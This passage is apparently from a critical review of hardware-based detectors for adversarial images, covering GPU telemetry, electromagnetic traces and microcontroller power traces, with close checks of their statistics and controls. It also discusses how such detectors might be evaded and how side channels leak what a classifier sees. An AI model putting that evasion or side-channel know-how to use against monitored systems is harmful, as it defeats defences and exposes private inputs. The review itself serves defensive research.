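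There is separate evidence that the cache can reveal a picture's class. Wang, Hafiz and colleagues (2022), in *Stealthy Inference Attack on DNN via Cache-based Side-Channel Attacks*, ran a spy program on the same Intel Xeon server as an image classifier. The program repeatedly removed selected pieces of the machine-learning library from the cache and timed how long each took to reload. A fast load meant the classifier had just used that piece of code. The attack used counts of these fast loads, for functions such as the one that launches a convolution, to try to identify which of five kinds of flower the picture showed.

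The spy had only one trace per picture, and its success rate ranged from 31% for DenseNet-169 to 76% for MobileNet v1, a small network designed for phones. Random guessing among five equally common classes would be right 20% of the time. Since an ordinary network calls the same functions for every picture, the spy was probably detecting differences in timing. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier attack that inferred MNIST pixel values from the duration of individual multiplications. They do not say whether they mixed the classes during measurement. If they did not, slow changes in the server could also have helped their classifier.

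If the signal is real, it depends heavily on the network. The same spy program that identified three flowers in four on MobileNet v1 identified fewer than two in five on the two VGG networks, which are an older and larger design. The results also depended on how the traces were processed. Wang and colleagues raised their success rate at telling daisies from other flowers on DenseNet-169 from 45% to 67% by changing only the setting of their noise filter. Two studies that used different networks and cleaned their data differently could therefore disagree even if the measurements in both were careful.

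### Perturbation size and choice of event

Derasari and colleagues used a small perturbation, with an ε of 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this changes each one by about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On an easy dataset, the model might still classify most pictures correctly, so a detector that looks for class mismatches would find few. A stronger attack would fool the model more often and change the activations more.

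However, Paul and Zuzak reported detecting FGSM inputs with ε as low as 0.01 from power traces, a much finer measurement than performance counters. Perturbation size is a plausible reason for the disagreement between the two counter studies, but confirming it would take measurements with the same counters at several values of ε.

The choice of event has somewhat better support as an explanation. In the 2018 experiment, cache misses separated the categories far more clearly than branches did, on the same processor and with the same networks. Bouhlal and Brust also attribute *AdvHunter*'s best result to cache misses. If Derasari and colleagues relied mainly on branches or instruction counts, they might have missed a signal. But the events most likely to respond to the picture are also the ones that other programs disturb most easily. *SoK* (2024), a review of attempts to detect cache attacks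 with performance counters, concludes that most promising results are unlikely to carry over to realistic use.

Searching through many events can turn up differences that are due to chance. If researchers test 100 events that have no connection to adversarial inputs, about five will still show a difference at the 5% significance level. Some of the 1% differences that Derasari and colleagues saw could have arisen this way, which would also explain why they were inconsistent. Choosing the most accurate event after seeing the results can also make a detector look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the event on one set of pictures and measuring the accuracy on another.

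### No replication so far

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of either experiment. Paul and Zuzak list *AdvHunter*'s accuracy next to their own, but they measured power on microcontrollers, so their work does not test *AdvHunter*'s result. They also describe *AdvHunter* as dependent on the type of hardware, which is another reason not to expect the same accuracy on a different processor.

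In a March 2025 talk, Alam presented a similar method of looking for backdoors, based on memory use, CPU activity and cache behaviour. An attacker plants a backdoor in a model, often during training, so that the model misbehaves when a hidden trigger appears. Detecting backdoors this way would not show that counters can also detect ordinary adversarial inputs.

Researchers could test the main explanations together without special equipment. They could run legitimate pictures, FGSM pictures at several strengths, and pictures with random noise of equal size on one CPU in shuffled order, recording both cache misses and branches. They could then analyse the readings twice, once with all classes pooled and once within each predicted class. If only the within-class analysis detected the FGSM pictures, and it did not flag the noisy ones, class mismatch would be a credible explanation for the opposite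 results.

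## System readings on an embedded GPU

Bouhlal and Brust, of the German Aerospace Center, interleaved legitimate, adversarial and noisy images and took separate hardware readings for each one. They presented the experiment at a German aerospace congress in 2025 and published the paper in 2026. They used an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer with a built-in GPU, made for drones and other machines that process images on board.

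The network finds ships in satellite photographs. It is a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. It outputs the probability that each pixel shows a ship, and counts the pixel as ship if that probability is above 0.5. On legitimate validation pictures, the model reached an intersection over union of 0.90. This is the area shared by the predicted and true ships, divided by the total area that either covers.

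Bouhlal and Brust made 10,000 altered pictures with each of ten settings. Two were gradient attacks, FGSM with an ε of 0.02 and PGD with an ε of 0.1. The other eight required no knowledge of the model and used random noise, blur, colour inversion or salt-and-pepper noise (which turns randomly chosen pixels white or black), each at two strengths.

The random noise is a control. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the stronger noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, while PGD changed no pixel by more than 0.1, so the noise was about as large as the attack or larger. The weaker noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, was two and a half times as large as the FGSM perturbation.

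### Warm-up, full memory and round-robin order

When Bouhlal and Brust ran each kind of picture as one long series, the GPU warmed up and two caches grew. The operating system kept recently read files in memory, and the machine-learning software kept GPU memory reserved for quick reuse. On large datasets, the memory pressure eventually stalled the device.

They therefore switched to a round-robin order, with one legitimate picture and one from each of the ten altered sets in every round. This evens out slow drift. If the temperature rose steadily by 20 °C over 110,000 inferences, running each kind of picture as one long series would make the first and last kinds differ by about 18 °C on average. In round-robin order, they would differ by less than 0.002 °C. But if the order within each round is fixed, each kind always follows the same other kind and could be affected by the heat or cached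 data it leaves behind. Shuffling each round would prevent this.

Research on brain signals shows how much the order of measurement can matter. One group reported that a classifier could tell from a person's EEG which of 40 kinds of object they were looking at, with 82.9% accuracy. The person had seen all the pictures of one kind in a single block, and each block supplied both training and test data. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020), in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, explain that the classifier was using slow drift in the signal, which indicated when each picture was shown. Accuracy fell to chance when the pictures came in random order. *Training on the test set?* (2018) reports near-perfect accuracy even for labels that varied by block and were unrelated to the pictures' content. The original group replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation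 bias in EEG classification* (2020) that accuracy was still about 50% with properly filtered data, though it accepted that drift had made the original task easier. The 15-second blocks that Zoppi and Ceccarelli used carry a similar risk.

### Detection scores

Bouhlal and Brust collected three groups of features for every picture:

- Hardware readings came from tegrastats, Nvidia's monitoring tool for Jetson devices. It logged memory use, processor load, temperatures and power every 10 milliseconds. The detector received the mean and standard deviation of each reading, plus the change in GPU load and GPU power during the inference.
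- Profiling features combined the running times of the network's operations with the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the output probabilities.
- Image features described the picture before it reached the network, including its brightness, edges, texture, fine detail and file size.

They trained a separate detector for each alteration and feature group on 14,000 pictures, then tested it on 3,000 legitimate and 3,000 altered ones. The table gives the AUC.

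| Alteration | Hardware | Profiling | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 0.493 | 0.710 | 1.000 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.489 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| Blur, weaker | 0.500 | 0.530 | 1.000 |
| Blur, stronger | 0.484 | 0.568 | 1.000 |
| Random noise, 0.05 | 0.507 | 0.530 | 1.000 |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 0.492 | 0.654 | 1.000 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 1% of pixels | 0.490 | 0.587 | 1.000 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 9% of pixels | 0.501 | 0.891 | 1.000 |
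| Inversion, factor 0.5 | 0.487 | 0.521 | 1.000 |
| Inversion, factor 1.0 | 0.491 | 0.528 | 1.000 |

Detectors using the hardware readings did no better than guessing for any alteration. The profiling features worked well for PGD and strong salt-and-pepper noise, but not well enough for a practical alarm. The PGD detector caught 94% of attacked pictures but also flagged 25% of legitimate ones. With image features, the FGSM detector missed 6 of 3,000 attacked pictures and flagged 14 of 3,000 legitimate ones.

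### The useful profiling features described the output

Where profiling worked best, the most informative features were the statistics of the output probabilities, and the running times contributed less. The profiling scores are therefore not clear evidence that attacks changed how the network ran, although Bouhlal and Brust write that perturbations affect the model's "runtime behavior or execution patterns". In one of their examples, an FGSM perturbation stops the model from marking a ship, which can lower the maximum probability without changing the number of operations or the time they take. Any program with access to the probabilities could calculate the same statistics without monitoring the hardware.

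These statistics did respond more to gradient attacks than to random noise of similar size. The AUC was 0.889 for PGD and 0.654 for the stronger noise. For FGSM it was 0.710, compared with 0.530 for noise two and a half times as large. However, strong salt-and-pepper noise, which is made without any information about the model, scored as high as PGD. The detectors probably responded to disturbed outputs regardless of the cause.

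Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) had already used output statistics to detect attacks on segmentation models. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, they measured how uncertain five networks were about each pixel of a street scene. One network was a DeepLabv3+, the design Bouhlal and Brust also used. Average detection accuracy was 89.36% with the best-performing thresholds. They trained their supervised detectors on a single weak attack and tested them on different ones, which is harder than detecting a familiar attack. The detectors did poorly on DeepLabv3+ against an untargeted, repeated form of FGSM, because the attacked network often mislabelled large areas with little uncertainty.

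### What the null result excludes

A null result is informative only if the test was large enough to reveal a real difference. When a detector's scores contain no information, the AUC from m legitimate and n altered pictures varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√((m + n + 1) / (12 · m · n))

With 3,000 pictures in each group, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.0075 when the groups don't differ, so 95% of such tests would give an AUC between 0.485 and 0.515. Nine of the ten hardware results fall in this range, and the tenth, 0.484 for strong blur, is just outside it, which is unremarkable among ten tests.

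If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A gap of 0.05 standard deviations gives an AUC of 0.514, which this test could easily have missed. A gap of 0.1 gives 0.528, nearly four standard errors above 0.5, and would almost certainly have shown. Even that would be of little use for judging a single picture.

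This limit applies only to the scores that this classifier produced from these readings. Bouhlal and Brust do not name the type of classifier, and another type might find a pattern that theirs missed. The limit also does not translate directly into watts, because it depends on how much the readings normally vary. If GPU power had a standard deviation of 1 watt across legitimate pictures, 0.05 standard deviations would be 50 milliwatts.

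The split between training and test data may also have hidden a very weak signal. Seven of the ten hardware AUC scores are slightly below 0.5. In round-robin order, an original and its altered copies run close together, at almost the same temperature and memory use. If the original was in the training data and a copy in the test data, the detector could match the two by these readings and wrongly label the copy "legitimate". This would push the AUC below 0.5 and could cancel out a small real difference. Keeping each original and its copies on the same side of the split would prevent this.

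Researchers could run a more sensitive test on the same pairs by subtracting each original's readings from those of its altered copy. This would remove most of the drift and the natural differences between pictures, and so show more clearly whether an attack changes the load at all. A defender could not use this method without the original picture.

### Why the readings contained so little

Bouhlal and Brust offer two explanations. One is that tegrastats measures the whole device, so the operating system's background tasks add noise. The other is that the perturbations are subtle, and any effect on the load is smaller than the normal fluctuations.

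The tool's documentation supports the first explanation. Nvidia's *Tegrastats Utility* describes the CPU figures as "rough approximations" and the GPU figure as the share of time the GPU was active. A GPU that is busy throughout an inference would show the same figure whether its circuits switched many bits or few. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How to get TensorRT model Energy consumptionn of AGX Orin?*, no tool can measure the power of a single application on this device.

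But background noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the running times in the profiling group came from the model's own operations and were still less informative than the output statistics. For inverted pictures, the whole profiling group scored below 0.53, so the running times cannot have added much. This fits the expectation that an ordinary network carries out the same operations for every picture.

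The hardware readings also failed to reveal strong blur and inverted colours, so the subtlety of the perturbations is not a complete explanation either. An inverted picture is about as varied as its original and might switch a similar number of bits, but blur removes fine detail and should make neighbouring values more alike, which might reduce the switching.

A slow power sensor probably contributed as well. *PowerSensor3* puts the time resolution of the Orin's built-in sensor at about 0.1 seconds, so a log written every 10 milliseconds would repeat each power value about ten times. If an inference took 50 milliseconds, the log might contain only one or two different power values, which would partly reflect what the device was doing beforehand. Bouhlal and Brust suggest using tools that isolate the inference from other processes, but these would not make the sensor faster.

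The sensor's accuracy matters less, because a constant error cancels out when researchers compare two groups of pictures. Shalavi, Khoshsirat and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate Calibration of Power Measurements from Internal Power Sensors on NVIDIA Jetson*, compared the built-in sensors of four Jetson models with an oscilloscope. The sensors underreported the actual power by up to half, but the gap was nearly constant. For the AGX Orin, the actual power was about 1.02 times the reading plus 3.1 watts. Shalavi and colleagues averaged their data over 100 milliseconds, however, so their results do not show whether the sensor follows faster changes.

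Running the network repeatedly on each picture for two seconds would give about 20 separate power values. The external meter in *PowerSensor3* is faster, taking 20,000 samples per second. Its developers have already used it on an AGX Orin, although it too measures the whole device.

### Could the file format explain the perfect image scores?

The image detectors reached an AUC of 1.000 for all ten alterations, but they may have relied on something other than the alteration. Their features included file size and the error from compressing the picture again as a JPEG. The ship dataset supplies its pictures as JPEG files. JPEG compression discards fine detail to save space, which can damage an FGSM perturbation, so researchers often save adversarial pictures in a lossless format such as PNG, which usually produces much larger files. Bouhlal and Brust do not state which format they used. If the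 original and altered pictures were saved in different formats, file size alone could have separated them.

This has happened in research on detecting AI-generated images. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) found that many datasets stored real photographs as JPEGs and generated images as PNGs. A detector trained on such data had partly learned to recognise JPEG files. It classified 80.5% of uncompressed real portraits as real, but 94.8% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression.

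Some evidence from the ship experiment counts against file size as the main explanation. Bouhlal and Brust found that texture and fine detail were most informative for most alterations, and average colour for inverted pictures. They do not single out file size. The detector for fully inverted pictures also made 46 errors in 6,000, which would be surprising if file size had revealed which pictures were inverted. Compression error did matter for FGSM, but that fits either explanation, because the perturbation adds fine detail that JPEG compression removes.

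Most of these alterations should be easy to detect in any format. Blur removes fine detail, and FGSM adds a pixel-by-pixel pattern to smooth water. Repeating the test with every picture, including the originals, saved using the same software and settings would show whether the format contributed. Even then, the image features would not be a specific test for attacks, because they detected random noise and blur just as well as FGSM and PGD. On a real aircraft, haze or a noisy camera sensor might set off the same alarm.

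## Electromagnetic traces from an FPGA accelerator

The power sensor on the Jetson board delivered about ten new values a second. Ding and colleagues recorded up to 20 billion samples a second, or more than a hundred per clock cycle of their chip. Their 2023 detector, EMShepherd, checks whether the electromagnetic trace fits the class the network predicted, rather than looking for inputs that load the hardware unusually.

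The networks ran on a Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit, an accelerator design for FPGAs, clocked at 150 MHz. A probe near the board picked up its electromagnetic field, and an oscilloscope recorded the signal throughout each inference. Most of the tests used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and Fashion MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. LeNet-5 classified 91.2% of them correctly. A larger, seven-layer network modelled on the VGG design classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 90.5% accuracy.

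EMShepherd receives only the trace and the predicted class. Ding and colleagues trained it on legitimate pictures alone, so every attack in the tests was new to it, whereas Zoppi and Ceccarelli tested their detector only on attacks it had trained on. Paul and Zuzak, who later detected attacks from a microcontroller's power use, describe EMShepherd as a classifier trained to tell legitimate from adversarial inputs, but the 2023 paper contradicts this.

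### From a trace to an alarm

A trace has bursts of strong signal while the chip is calculating and quieter periods between them. EMShepherd filters the trace around the clock frequency and cuts it into one segment per burst. Different pictures changed the strength of the bursts but not their number. On the VGG network, the length of each layer's segment was proportional to the number of multiplications in that layer. Both findings fit a network that performs the same operations for every picture.

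The software then slides a short window along each segment and calculates the signal's strength at each frequency. It keeps the 15 frequency bands closest to the clock frequency and discards the rest as noise. The result is a spectrogram, a small image with time on one axis and frequency on the other.

For each segment, Ding and colleagues trained a separate image classifier to infer from the spectrogram what kind of clothing the network was processing. Accuracy was 70% on the best segment and above 60% on several others, but only 10%, the same as random guessing, on some segments from a later layer, so EMShepherd uses only the convolution layers. The classifiers tended to confuse similar items, such as sandals with sneakers or shirts with coats. Accuracy on the first segment fell from 65% to 32% when the sampling rate was cut from 2 billion to 1 billion samples a second.

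Each classifier produces ten scores, one per class, and EMShepherd joins the scores from all the segments into one list. Even an undecided classifier can contribute. For one sneaker, the first segment's classifier gave "sneaker" a score of 0.88, while a later one gave "sneaker" 0.49 and "sandal" 0.48. If that later classifier normally gives the two classes nearly equal scores, a confident answer from it would be suspicious.

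The last step uses a separate anomaly detector for each predicted class. Each detector is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the list into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the list from them. It was trained only on lists from legitimate pictures of its class, so it reconstructs similar lists well and others poorly. EMShepherd raises an alarm if the autoencoder's loss, mainly the reconstruction error, exceeds a threshold.

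This analysis took 169 milliseconds after the network had finished. A camera running at 30 frames a second captures five frames in that time. The segment classifiers took 128 of those milliseconds, so running them in parallel would shorten the delay.

### A sandal classified as a trouser

A Carlini-Wagner attack made the network classify a sandal as "trouser". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trace classifiers usually give real trousers a "trouser" score of about 0.9, but give the altered sandal 0.5 for "sandal", 0.3 for "sneaker" and 0.05 for "trouser". Because the network's answer was "trouser", EMShepherd passes these scores to its trouser autoencoder. The autoencoder was not trained on scores like these, so it reconstructs them badly, which triggers the alarm.

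The trace is abnormal only for a trouser, so if the network had classified the input as a sandal, the same scores would have gone to the sandal autoencoder and might well have passed. Ding and colleagues did not report whether adversarial inputs raised or lowered the signal overall, and their method does not depend on the direction of the change.

They did not show the sandal's trace, but they plotted the trace scores of a picture altered by PGD. These differed from both the scores of a legitimate picture of the original class and those of the predicted class, but were closer to the original class, as expected from a class mismatch.

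### Detection rates

The tests covered the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and three versions of PGD, which measure the size of a perturbation by L1, L2 or L∞. L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the pixels, L2 is the ordinary geometric distance between the original and altered pictures, and L∞ is the largest change to any pixel. For each wrong label, the researchers selected 9,000 adversarial pictures, 1,000 from each of the nine other classes.

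They published detection rates for two of the attacks, with the threshold set to flag 10% of legitimate pictures:

| Wrong label | PGD (L2) | Carlini-Wagner (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirt | 74.9% | 72.4% |
| Coat | 67.4% | 100% |
| Shirt | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| Dress | 99.5% | 100% |
| Bag | 99.9% | 100% |
| Trouser, pullover, sandal, sneaker, ankle boot | 100% each | 100% each |
| Average of all ten | 91.0% | 93.8% |

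Ding and colleagues give the overall average as 94%, slightly more than these figures support. In their abstract, they report a detection rate of 100% "on most types of adversarial samples". Detection did reach 100% for 13 of the 20 combinations of attack and label, but not for every label under either attack. In the introduction, they more cautiously report over 90% detection with a false positive rate below 10%. If one input in a thousand were adversarial, a false positive rate of 10% would make about 99% of alarms false.

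For all five attacks, the paper reports an F1 score, defined as

F = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

where TP is the share of adversarial pictures detected, FN the share missed and FP the false positive rate. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that flags everything scores 0.667. Averaged over the ten labels, the scores were 0.97 for PGD with L1, 0.96 for PGD with L∞, 0.94 for PGD with L2, 0.94 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.92 for DeepFool.

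The trace classifiers' scores depended more on the label than on the attack. For trousers, sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, the score was 0.999 for every attack, which requires a false positive rate of about 0.2% or less. For shirts, it fell to 0.756 for both Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. LeNet-5 also has trouble with shirts, which it often confuses with T-shirts, pullovers and coats.

The detection rate of about two-thirds for shirts may average very different rates for different original classes. Six of the nine other classes do not look much like shirts, and a detector that caught every attack from those six and none from T-shirts, pullovers or coats would score 67%. This is only a guess, because Ding and colleagues did not break down the results by original class, but a class mismatch should be hardest to detect between classes that look alike. Attacks between similar classes can still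 be dangerous, for example when a car misreads one speed limit as another.

### Colour photographs

On the VGG network, the classifiers for the five convolution layers identified the class of a CIFAR-10 photograph 27 to 49% of the time. Ding and colleagues report only one attack on this network, PGD with L1, and say EMShepherd detected close to 100% of the adversarial inputs "with some false positives". They do not give the false positive rate, but it can be estimated from the F1 scores. If the detector caught every adversarial input, the rate is 2/F − 2, where F is the F1 score. The score was highest for deer, at 0.906, which implies a false positive rate of about 21%, and lowest for horse, at 0.821, which implies about 44%.

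These rates are much too high for practical use, although a better instrument might lower them. Because the inferences were longer, the researchers had to sample at 1 billion points a second, the speed at which accuracy on the clothing pictures had dropped by half. They also chose an "optimal" threshold for this test. If they used the adversarial pictures to find it, a defender who had only legitimate pictures would do worse.

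### Comparison with software detectors

Ding and colleagues compared EMShepherd with four software detectors on the clothing pictures, again with a false positive rate of 10%. These are averages of the published rates for the ten labels:

| Detector | What it examines | PGD (L2) | Carlini-Wagner (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMShepherd | Electromagnetic trace | 91.0% | 93.8% |
| MagNet | Input picture | 86.0% | 67.8% |
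| Feature Squeezing | Input picture | 58.0% | 68.5% |
| Network Invariant Checking | Activations | 54.2% | 81.8% |
| Kernel Density Estimation | Activations | 53.9% | 57.6% |

Surprisingly, detection from a noisy external signal did better than detection from the activations that produce it. A trace cannot contain more information about the activations than the activations do, so the gap must come from how well each detector used its data. An equally thorough detector with direct access to the activations should be able to match EMShepherd or do better. The software detectors did better on some of the difficult labels. For example, MagNet caught 87.4% of the PGD pictures labelled "shirt", compared with 68.0% for EMShepherd.

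### A network trained to resist FGSM

In the most informative test, Ding and colleagues trained a LeNet-5 on legitimate and FGSM pictures, all correctly labelled. The trained network resisted FGSM but not the Carlini-Wagner attack. Because FGSM no longer worked, they counted an alarm on an FGSM picture as a false positive. EMShepherd flagged all the Carlini-Wagner pictures, 2.6% of the legitimate and FGSM pictures combined, and 5.1% of the FGSM pictures alone.

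EMShepherd mostly responded when the network gave a wrong answer, as expected of a detector of class mismatch. If it had been recognising altered pixels, it should have flagged most of the FGSM pictures. Zoppi and Ceccarelli, by contrast, had found that failed attacks were about as detectable as successful ones using GPU telemetry.

The alteration may still have had some effect. If the test contained equal numbers of legitimate and FGSM pictures, at most about 0.1% of the legitimate ones raised an alarm. Some of the flagged FGSM pictures may still have fooled the network. Training taught this network to treat FGSM pictures like their originals, so a network without that training might produce more unusual traces for altered pictures that it classifies correctly.

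### Missing controls

Ding and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size as the attacks. The FGSM result partly makes up for this, but only on the specially trained network. Running noisy images through the ordinary LeNet-5 would have been a simple check.

The EMShepherd paper also does not report how often the detector flagged legitimate pictures that the network misclassified. LeNet-5 misclassified 8.8% of its pictures, and software detectors tend to flag such errors. The detector in *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021), which looks for contradictions between a picture and its label, flagged about 75 to 83% of naturally misclassified pictures. In *AdvCheck* (2023), several existing detectors flagged around 70%. If EMShepherd flagged 75 to 83% of LeNet-5's errors, these alone would produce a false positive rate of about 7%.

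But the results for sneakers and ankle boots are near-perfect, so there can have been almost no such alarms for these labels. Either the network made hardly any mistakes with them, or EMShepherd accepted most of the mistakes, or the test left them out. EMShepherd may accept some errors because each autoencoder, as the paper defines it, trains on all the legitimate pictures that the network gave its label, including misclassified ones. Ordinary errors are also more likely than adversarial ones to involve an item that resembles the predicted class.

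The paper does not give the order of the measurements either, so slow drift may have made the adversarial traces look abnormal. A detector trained only on legitimate traces is especially prone to this error because it flags anything unfamiliar. The low alarm rate for FGSM images is some evidence against drift, unless those traces were recorded in the same session as the legitimate ones.

### Other boards and probe positions

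Ding and colleagues describe EMShepherd as a "plug and play" device that users can easily move to other hardware. They tested it on one board and did not report moving the probe or trying a second board of the same model.

Research on stealing encryption keys suggests that differences between devices would matter. *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* (2026) points out that such studies have often overlooked whether a model trained on one device works on another, and that even supposedly identical devices differ. Training on several devices may solve the problem. In *EM-X-DL* (2020), Danial, Das and colleagues trained a network on traces from several copies of a microcontroller and attacked its encryption with over 90% accuracy from a single electromagnetic trace.

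Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2023) ran a closer test in *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators*. They built a voltage sensor into an FPGA next to an Nvidia accelerator design and trained a detector on traces of normal inferences and several kinds of attack. The detector was 94.0% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 41–48% when they moved the sensor elsewhere on the chip. Adding some traces from the new positions to the training data raised it to 70–91%. An external probe might be more or less sensitive to its position, but a user of EMShepherd should expect to retrain it after installation.

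### Evasion and privacy

Ding and colleagues argue that it would be "extremely hard" to design an adversarial input that also evades EMShepherd, because the electromagnetic signal depends on the computation in a complex way. They did not test this, and their results suggest that choosing the right target label is an easy way to evade it. About a third of the attacks that aimed for "shirt" evaded detection without any attempt to control the trace. An attacker also may not need to predict the electromagnetic field. If the trace reflects the activations, it might be enough to make the activations resemble those of a real trouser image, and the paper assumes that the attacker knows the whole network.

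Yan and colleagues tried to evade their own detector. Their simulated attacker submitted up to 65,536 slightly different inputs, measured the resulting traces and used the detector's responses to work out which changes made an input look normal. The attack almost never succeeded, which they attribute partly to noise in the power measurements. But the attacker could change each pixel by at most about one brightness level out of 256, so the test does not rule out evasion with larger changes.

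The paper also presents EMShepherd as a way to protect privacy because the detector never receives the picture, but EMShepherd works only because the trace reveals something about what the picture shows. *I Know What You See* (2018) had already reconstructed handwritten digits from the power traces of an FPGA accelerator. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) reconstructed 224 × 224 photographs in colour, although they measured only a network's first layer in favourable conditions, and a generative model supplied some of the detail. A hospital that gave an outside company the traces of its scans could therefore reveal information about its patients.

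## Power traces from microcontrollers

Paul and Zuzak designed AdvScan for much smaller devices than those EMShepherd monitors. Unlike EMShepherd, it needs neither a fast oscilloscope nor a second neural network to analyse the traces. Its reported detection rate is the highest of any hardware monitor for adversarial inputs discussed so far. They tested it on two ARM microcontrollers, one with a Cortex-M4 core and one with a Cortex-M33. Each ran three small networks, which classified MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, and short spoken words from the Speech Commands dataset.

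The attacks were FGSM and PGD, each at ten values of ε from 0.01 to 0.1, and three versions of Carlini-Wagner at ten settings each. AdvScan classified 318,360 of the 318,400 test inputs correctly, missing 40 attacks and flagging no legitimate inputs.

| Network | Test inputs per board | Attacks missed, Cortex-M4 | Attacks missed, Cortex-M33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 46,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Photographs | 46,000 | 7 | 3 |
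| Spoken words | 67,200 | 15 | 9 |

The overall accuracy was 99.987%. The paper also gives 99.984%, which is the accuracy on the Cortex-M4 alone.

### From a voltage to an alarm

The voltage across the 10-ohm resistor in the chip's supply line rises by 10 millivolts for every additional milliamp the chip draws. An external converter measures this voltage 105 million times a second and records 5,000 samples, spanning about 48 microseconds, from the network's final layer.

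Before deployment, the user records one trace for each of about 100 legitimate inputs per class. A filter removes everything except a narrow band around 26.25 MHz. For each class, AdvScan picks one filtered trace at random as the template and correlates it with each of the others. Correlation compares the shapes of two traces and ignores their overall strength, giving 1 for identical shapes and 0 for unrelated ones. These correlations show how much traces from legitimate inputs of that class normally vary.

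When the network labels a new input "deer", AdvScan correlates the input's trace with the deer template. A t-test then converts the gap between this correlation and the deer average into a p-value, the probability that a legitimate deer would produce a gap at least as large. AdvScan raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.00001. Like EMShepherd, it looks for a mismatch between the trace and the predicted class and learns only from legitimate inputs.

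### Making single traces usable

Single raw traces of legitimate and PGD photographs looked alike, and only averages over 150 traces showed a difference, so Paul and Zuzak tried filtering. All their traces had a peak at 26.25 MHz, which they attributed to the chip's regular activity because random noise would not produce one so consistently. After filtering, single traces of a legitimate and an adversarial input visibly differed, although the gap between their correlations was still small.

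In an earlier experiment, *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) used the same type of Cortex-M4 microcontroller and the same size of resistor to detect tampering with the network itself, but filtered the traces around 225 kHz, a frequency more than a hundred times lower than AdvScan's. Michscan always ran the same test input and needed five traces of it. With three, it raised a false alarm in 205 of 400 tests of unaltered networks. AdvScan doesn't explain why a single trace is enough, even though its inputs vary.

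The AdvScan filter is so narrow that it removes nearly all of a trace's shape. A 48-microsecond recording cannot separate frequencies less than about 21 kHz apart, and the filter passes a band only 20 kHz wide. The filtered trace is therefore close to a pure sine wave, which can differ between inputs only in strength and phase (the timing of its peaks). Correlation ignores strength, so AdvScan probably compares mostly phase. The correlation between two sine waves of the same frequency is the cosine of their phase difference, so a correlation of 0.95 corresponds to a shift of about 18 degrees, or 1.9 nanoseconds.

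An adversarial input could cause such a phase shift, because different parts of a chip switch at slightly different moments in each clock cycle, but a change in temperature or supply voltage could also cause one. The paper does not discuss phase.

This also makes alignment critical. The converter takes four samples per cycle at 26.25 MHz, so a recording that starts one sample late is off by a quarter of a cycle, and its correlation with an otherwise identical template would fall from 1 to about 0. Paul and Zuzak marked the start and end of the layer with trigger signals. A company that has licensed a sealed program cannot add these signals, and the researchers suggest that it could instead find the layer by matching patterns in the trace. They do not report testing this method, which would have to locate the layer to within a fraction of a sample.

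### Why the final layer works best

To choose a layer, Paul and Zuzak ran a single PGD input through each of two networks and calculated a p-value for every layer. Deeper layers tended to have lower p-values, and the final layer had the lowest.

One input per network is little evidence, but there is good reason to expect this pattern. The final layer has one neuron per class, and the network chooses the class whose neuron has the highest activation, so these activations are nearly the class scores. An attack is designed to change those scores. Early layers respond to simple features that many classes share, such as edges and colours, and a faint perturbation changes their activations only slightly.

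In another experiment, the researchers altered handwritten 0s so that the network read them as 6s. Legitimate 0s strongly activated the neuron for 0 but not the neuron for 6, while the altered 0s suppressed the first and activated the second. Inputs with unusual activations also had unusual power traces, which the researchers took as evidence that the two are linked.

However, they measured the two kinds of anomaly against different classes. The activation score was the distance from the average legitimate 0, while the power score for an attacked picture was how much its power trace differed from the template for 6. A real 6 would also be far from the average 0, so the activation score does not show that the attacked pictures were unusual for the class the network predicted. Comparing their activations with those of real 6s would have been more informative.

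An attacked picture may have less decisive scores than a clean one. The version of Carlini-Wagner in this study stops changing the picture once the target class has the highest score, so 0 may remain a close second. But an untidy handwritten 6 could have similar scores without any attack.

### A test for the wrong quantity

The paper gives this formula for the one-sample t-test:

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n)

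Here x̄ is the average of n values, s is their standard deviation and μ₀ is the value compared with the average. In AdvScan, the n values would be the legitimate correlations and μ₀ the correlation of the new trace. The problem is that s/√n measures the uncertainty of the average, which is much smaller than the normal variation between single traces.

Suppose 100 legitimate deer images have an average correlation of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A new deer image with a correlation of 0.893 would be ordinary, only 0.7 standard deviations below the average. But the formula divides the gap of 0.007 by 0.001, which gives a t of magnitude 7 and a p-value far below 0.00001, so AdvScan would raise an alarm.

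With n = 100, a p-value of 0.00001 corresponds to a t of about 4.66, so the formula would flag any trace more than 0.47 standard deviations from the average. If the correlations follow a bell curve, as Paul and Zuzak found, it would flag about 64% of legitimate inputs. The chance of ten legitimate inputs in a row passing would be about 1 in 28,000, which does not fit a result of no false positives.

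A test of one new reading has to allow for the variation of that reading as well as the uncertainty of the average:

t = (x_new − x̄) / (s · √(1 + 1/n))

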